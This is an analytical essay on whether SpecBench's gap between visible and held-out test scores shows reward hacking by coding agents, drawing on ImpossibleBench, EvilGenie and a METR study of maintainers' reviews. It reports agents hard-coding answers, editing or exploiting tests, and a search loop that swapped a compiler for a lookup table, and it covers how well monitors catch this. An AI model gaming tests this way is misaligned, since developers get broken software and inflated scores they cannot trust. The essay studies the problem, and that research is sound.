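SpecBench's reference programs prove that one program can satisfy all the tests. Notation from *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, shows what remains unproved. Let B(T) be the behaviours that the tests check, B(P) those that the task description requires, and B(G) those of the reference program. In a well-formed task,

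B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

so the tests check only required behaviour, and the reference program does everything required. A reference program that passes the tests establishes only B(T) ⊆ B(G). SpecBench's premise is B(T) ⊆ B(P), which does not follow. The original Pylint fix passed its tests because it contained `get_annotation`, but that name was in B(T) and B(G) without being in B(P).

Some benchmark designers acknowledge this limit. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning engineering, treats its reference solution as proof that a task is feasible, not as the only acceptable answer. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) reports that its hidden tests failed on the original code and passed after the historical fix, but notes that this does not show the prompt was sufficient.

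### Checks a designer can run

The most direct check is to match each held-out test with the sentences of the specification that require its result. For a test that combines features, those sentences must include the rule for each feature and, where the rules could conflict, the rule that determines which one applies. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests from specifications, uses quotations for a similar task. A model that classifies failed tests must copy the relevant sentence word for word before it attributes a failure to a misleading specification, and the benchmark discards the verdict if the quotation doesn't match the text. This prevents a reviewer from attributing to the specification a requirement that came from general knowledge.

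A second check is to have several developers or agents write the program from the specification alone, without seeing either test suite. Suppose a test depends on an arbitrary choice between two equally natural options. The chance that five developers working independently would all choose the required option is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so at least one program would very likely fail the test and expose the problem. Five copies of one model may all make the same choice, so people or models from different companies would be better.

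An agent can fail a test because the test is difficult, even when the specification is adequate. Cuadron and Gupta therefore kept some requests that no agent had solved without seeing the tests, provided that reviewers judged the specification adequate. They call these requests "hard but fair", and they make up 575 of the benchmark's 4,404 specifications. The reviewers were three models from different companies, and all three had to approve every specification. Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that the specifications and tests are not independent, because the reviewers could see the hidden tests. A reader who knows the required answer may think a vague description is clearer than it is. It would be safer to have reviewers predict each result from the specification before seeing the test.

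Designers can also alter the reference program in ways the specification permits. They might reverse the order of rows where the query has no ORDER BY, reword error messages, or rename internal functions. Any test that the altered program fails requires something beyond the specification. Ding's experiment with withheld names did this for one kind of detail. The check takes little work because it needs no new programs, but it covers only the choices that designers think to vary.

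Reviewing the tests is particularly worthwhile if language models wrote them. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents built automated checks from written specifications. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks, and the false alarms came from checks that asserted more than the specification required. Agents can also help with the review. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches individual benchmark tasks for gaps in the specification and hidden dependencies on the environment.

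When a check finds an unfair test, the designer can loosen the test or add the missing requirement to the specification. An audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a terminal, found that 28 tasks, roughly a third of the benchmark, needed repair. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports a mismatch between the instructions and the tests in 57% of those 28. In one, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the test also required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical. The repair added that restriction to the instructions and kept the test.

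Loosening a test carries the opposite risk, that faulty programs will pass. *MLOps-Bench* guards against this by creating a plausible but faulty solution for each task and accepting the task only if that solution fails at least one test of the new behaviour for the intended reason. For the SQL database, a suitable faulty solution would be the program whose GROUP BY code looks up columns only in the first table. A revised test of grouping across joined tables should accept the department names in any order and still fail that program.

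## Whether the gap shows reward hacking, and what it says about software in use

A program can have a gap because it stores answers, because its features don't share data, or because some held-out tests are unfair. Zhao and colleagues call any gap above zero reward hacking, whatever its cause, and take a gap of zero to mean no hacking. They write that this rule follows directly from a formal definition published in 2022, but that definition compares two courses of action, while their rule compares two scores of a single program. The rule and the definition can therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

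### The formal definition

The definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They work in the setting of reinforcement learning, where an agent follows a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and collects rewards. Let J_proxy(π) be the average reward that policy π earns on the measured score, and J_true(π) what it earns on the real goal. The two rewards are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

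J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the measured score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, which means that raising the measured score never makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable. To earn more, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the most it can neglect in exchange is the kitchen, which is worth the same, so its true reward cannot fall. Yet a robot that cleans just the attic and bedroom gets 100% of the proxy reward and 67% of the true one. Under SpecBench's rule, it would have a gap of 33 points and count as a hacker, although hacking in the formal sense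 is impossible here.

If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy becomes hackable. A robot that had been cleaning the bedroom and kitchen can switch to cleaning only the attic, which raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

The same can happen with programs. In the table below, an agent develops a SQL database in four versions. The last row has the scores of the database that Zhao and colleagues inspected, and the other rows are invented.

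| Version | Visible | Held-out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 35 |
| 2 | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| 3 | 80% | 25% | 55 |
| 4 | 100% | 35% | 65 |

Each version scores higher than the one before on both the visible and held-out tests, so a developer who always kept the version with the highest visible score would have ended up with the best of the four. But the visible score was a poor measure of how well the software worked, and the gap between the two scores grew with each version.

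A gap of zero can also result from an edit that raises the visible score but lowers the held-out one. If an agent's edit takes a program from passing 50% of visible tests and 60% of held-out tests to passing 55% of both, the final gap is zero, which counts as no hacking under SpecBench's rule.

One run in SpecBench does fit the formal definition. A search loop replaced a genuine C compiler with a lookup table, which raised the visible score from 53% to 97% and lowered the held-out score from 43% to zero. This proves that the compiler task's visible tests are hackable, but so is nearly any set of visible tests, since someone could write a lookup table for it. It doesn't prove that other programs with gaps came from changes that raised the visible score and lowered the held-out score.

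Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose among all policies, including random mixtures, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. According to a corrected version of their second theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), if there are finitely many policies and they meet a mild condition, every true reward has some useful unhackable proxy, but it may not be the one a developer has. Hackability is therefore a property of the tests and the possible programs, so it can't be used to tell whether an agent gamed the tests or built the program badly.

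Zhao and colleagues could apply the formal definition to SpecBench's step-by-step scores by counting the steps at which the visible score rose and the held-out score fell. Some of those steps would be edits that broke something by accident, but a high count would support the term "reward hacking" better than the final gap does. Their earlier study came closer to applying the definition because it compared each result with a starting point. However, it also counted runs in which the real measure merely failed to improve, while the formal definition requires it to get worse.

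*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes comparing against a reference policy instead. In its traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds normally go with shorter commutes. Optimising speed counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy, which is typical human driving.

For SpecBench, a natural reference would be the program that the same agent writes from the specification alone, without the visible tests. Suppose the agent's finished database scores 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out tests, a gap of 65 points. If the reference database scored 25% on the held-out tests, using the visible tests improved the product despite the gap. If the reference scored 50%, using them made the product worse. SpecBench has no runs without visible tests, so either could be true.

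### The dispute over the name

The best argument for calling the gap reward hacking is that a developer who sees every test pass but receives a database that fails most realistic queries is misled just as much whether or not the agent cheated. Zhao and colleagues make this point and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They are also right that reward hacking doesn't require intent. The formal definition depends only on scores, and one of Skalse and colleagues' examples is an electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. An agent could therefore write its GROUP BY code in good faith and still be reward hacking. The objection to using the term here is that nobody has shown that the agent gave up a better database for a higher visible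 score.

In a narrower sense, reward hacking means that the agent exploits the tests. The main evidence against this is Zhao and colleagues' own reading of the programs. The table applies this definition to their four categories.

| Category | What the program does | Evidence that the agent exploited the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | Implements the system as a whole | None |
| Edge-case gap | Works in general but fails on unusual inputs | None |
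| Feature isolation | Handles each feature separately | None from the code alone |
| Deliberate exploit | Gets the visible results without doing the task | Strong |

Few of the programs were deliberate exploits. Zhao and colleagues call feature isolation "moderate" reward hacking in a heading, but write a few lines later that it is not deliberate reward hacking. These statements are compatible only if "reward hacking" has a broader meaning in the first than in the second. Readers of the abstract, which asks whether agents build working systems or "merely game the test suites", will probably have the narrower meaning in mind.

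Zhao and colleagues apply the term "reward hacking" even more loosely to Claude's C Compiler, taking its 14.5-point gap as proof that reward hacking also occurs in human-guided development. In the same passage, they attribute the gap to the structure of the test suite, not to the model's ability or the human's oversight. If the choice of tests is enough to produce a gap, a gap in an ordinary run is not evidence of gaming either. Other researchers have used the term more strictly. The Microsoft team, for example, declined to apply it to demos that passed every test without using the library behind them.

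Whether the gap is called reward hacking matters because the term suggests a remedy. A developer who believes that an agent is cheating will watch its transcripts for suspicious steps, forbid shortcuts or switch to a more honest model. None of these would fix a database with four separate ways of looking up columns. The agent that wrote it needs a failing test that combines features, or an instruction to design the shared parts first.

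### Benchmarks that measure cheating more directly

To measure exploitation, researchers need tasks that let them distinguish cheating from honest failure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests of two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradict the written description. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so a test might require a function to return 3 when the description implies 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a second that contradicts it.

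The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that follows them therefore scores zero, and any pass is a violation. An agent that follows them but writes poor code also scores zero, so unlike in SpecBench, lack of skill can't be mistaken for cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which are short programming-contest problems. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a very large effect on the conflicting contest problems, where GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. Its performance on the ordinary versions of the problems did not differ significantly. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the cheating rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Letting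 the agent flag a faulty task for a human and stop reduced that 54% to 9%, although this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

An experiment on SpecBench could test this by giving agents strict instructions not to exploit the tests. The instructions should shrink the gaps if they come mostly from cheating, but should make little difference if the gaps come from features that don't share data, because the agent isn't doing anything the instructions forbid.

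Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally cheated more, whereas SpecBench's gap tends to shrink as capability rises. The studies used different models and different measures of capability, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they would be surprising if both benchmarks measured the same behaviour. The evidence on whether newer models cheat more is also mixed. Cursor found signs of more cheating in newer models, but not in the GPT family. Within the Claude family, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less on the impossible tasks than the older Sonnet 3.7.

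The high rates on impossible tasks can't be applied to SpecBench, where every task has a legitimate solution, because a model might cheat only when no correct program can pass. Some passes on the impossible tasks were also fairly benign, many of them from agents that corrected the faulty test. This broke the instructions, but a developer might otherwise have welcomed it.

*EvilGenie* (November 2025) covers the more ordinary situation. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems and withheld up to ten tests for each, without telling the agents. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, for instance ones that accepted only one of many valid answers. On the other 145, hard-coded answers were rare, at 0.7% for Codex with GPT-5, 2.1% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and none for Gemini CLI. On the nine faulty problems,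 the rates ranged from 22% to 44%.

The researchers behind the benchmark read every program that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, which is a direct check on whether a gap implies cheating.

| What the researchers found | 145 fair problems | 9 faulty problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Rule of thumb that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 | 0 | 3 |
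| Honest attempt, too slow or missing an edge case | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Half of the 14 programs were hacks, but only two of the nine on fair problems were. The sample is tiny, and two in nine is consistent with a true share of anywhere from a few per cent to well over half. Even so, it shows that a program with a gap can easily be an honest attempt. SpecBench's combined tests are more demanding than these held-out tests, so a larger share of the failures they find should come from honest attempts.

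The held-out tests also missed some reward hacking. Claude Code wrote three programs for fair problems that relied on rules of thumb and passed every test, visible and held-out. It also hard-coded answers in some programs that still failed visible tests, so a search for programs with high visible scores and low held-out scores would overlook them. GPT-5, which judged programs by reading them, raised one false alarm on the fair problems and missed no known case. The held-out tests added little to such a judge, but Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld still consider them useful as a quick first filter, because no hard-coded solution to a fair problem passed them all.

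A judge may be less reliable on SpecBench, where the programs are thousands of lines long. Zhong and colleagues' model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting a task's solution or its held-out tests where an agent could find them, then recording whether the agent opens them. Every recorded case is genuine, but the benchmark detects only these two kinds of cheating, so its rates are lower limits on cheating overall. With similar traps, SpecBench could report a cheating rate and a gap for the same runs, and show whether the runs with large gaps were the ones with recorded violations.

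### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

Whatever its cause, a held-out failure would matter to developers if it predicted problems after release. The closest evidence comes from code review of patches that models wrote for SWE-bench. That benchmark's tests are already held out, so any further problems that reviewers find are in code that did well on unseen tests.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 contributions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the project's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each contribution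 into the project.

Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the inconsistency. The adjusted difference can be roughly calculated from the published figures. The models' patches passed the tests on 56% of issues on average, and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 points lower, or about 21%. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives about 31%, which is 25 points below the test pass rate. METR's own figure for the adjusted difference is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

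METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged, even after the adjustment. The standard error understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% rate. That rate is based on only 47 human patches and could easily be 7 points higher or lower, which would move the adjusted difference by about 3 points.

The result applies only partly to SpecBench because of why the patches were rejected. Some did not fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could in principle have caught. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. No combined test would catch that, so maintainers could still reject a program with a perfect held-out score. Patches from Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had fewer functional problems than those from Sonnet 3.7, and much of what remained wrong with them was code quality.

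METR does not present the result as a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and the models are now more than a year old. The patches were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 changed lines. The study shows that a patch can pass held-out tests and still be unacceptable to a maintainer, but it has no visible-test score, so there is no gap to compare with the maintainers' decisions.

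### A build tool that could build very little

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is closer to SpecBench because its agents wrote whole programs. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, re-created ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals. The agents turned each manual into a checklist of features, wrote tests for every item, planned the program, and then wrote code until all the tests passed. Separate agents audited the result.

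One of the ten was make, which reads a list of instructions and runs the commands needed to build a piece of software. SpecBench also has a task based on make. The agents' version passed all the tests they had written and went through more than 20 rounds of audit, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers learned this by using it to build real software, including the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, such as the database PostgreSQL. They found many missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

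The tests for less, a program for reading text files, had a simpler weakness. The program recognised eleven command-line options and stored their settings but never used them. The faults went unnoticed through four audits and a suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that it had any effect. Each fault involved a single feature, so new single-feature tests with stricter checks would have been enough to find them.

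In SpecBench's terms, make had a perfect visible score and very poor results in use. But SpecBench's designers wrote its visible tests, whereas the agents that wrote make also wrote the visible tests for it. They based both the program and the tests on the same reading of the manual, so a feature they had misunderstood could be wrong in both. Make is also a single case, chosen because it was the clearest, and the smaller utilities were much less of a problem.

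Shafique and colleagues also fuzz tested the repaired programs and the standard human-written versions, running them on random inputs and counting the distinct faults that made them crash or hang. They found five faults in the agents' programs and 19 in the human-written ones. Fuzz testing does not check whether the output is right, so a version of make that exits normally without building anything could pass. A program can therefore be robust but incomplete, and a single test score is unlikely to measure both robustness and completeness.

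### What a study of use would need

None of these studies measured SpecBench's gap and then followed the same programs into use. SpecBench's programs have both visible and held-out test scores, but no users. METR's patches have review decisions but no visible-test scores. The Wisconsin utilities have visible-test scores and a record of later repairs, but no separate held-out suite for the versions that first passed.

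How much a gap matters in use also depends on what users do. If w is the share of requests that combine features, the share of all requests that a program handles correctly is

(1 − w) × single-feature success rate + w × combined success rate

Suppose a database handles every simple query and 35% of combined ones, for a gap of 65 points. If 5% of its users' queries combine features, it answers about 97% of all queries correctly. If half do, it answers 67.5% correctly. SpecBench's held-out suites don't weight tests by how often people use the tested combinations, because nobody has measured that. The kind of failure also matters, since an error wastes the user's time, but a wrong headcount returned without an error may end up in a report.

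The make task would be a good place to start. SpecBench's runs should have produced roughly 60 agent-written versions of the tool, nearly all with high visible scores. Researchers could have each version build the Linux kernel and the 17 packages from the Wisconsin study, and compare the number of successful builds with the version's held-out score. About 30 versions would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. If the held-out score predicted the number of successful builds, developers would have a reason to rely on it for this kind of program. Other tasks would need their own workloads, such as published games for the two console emulators and real documents for the Markdown renderer.
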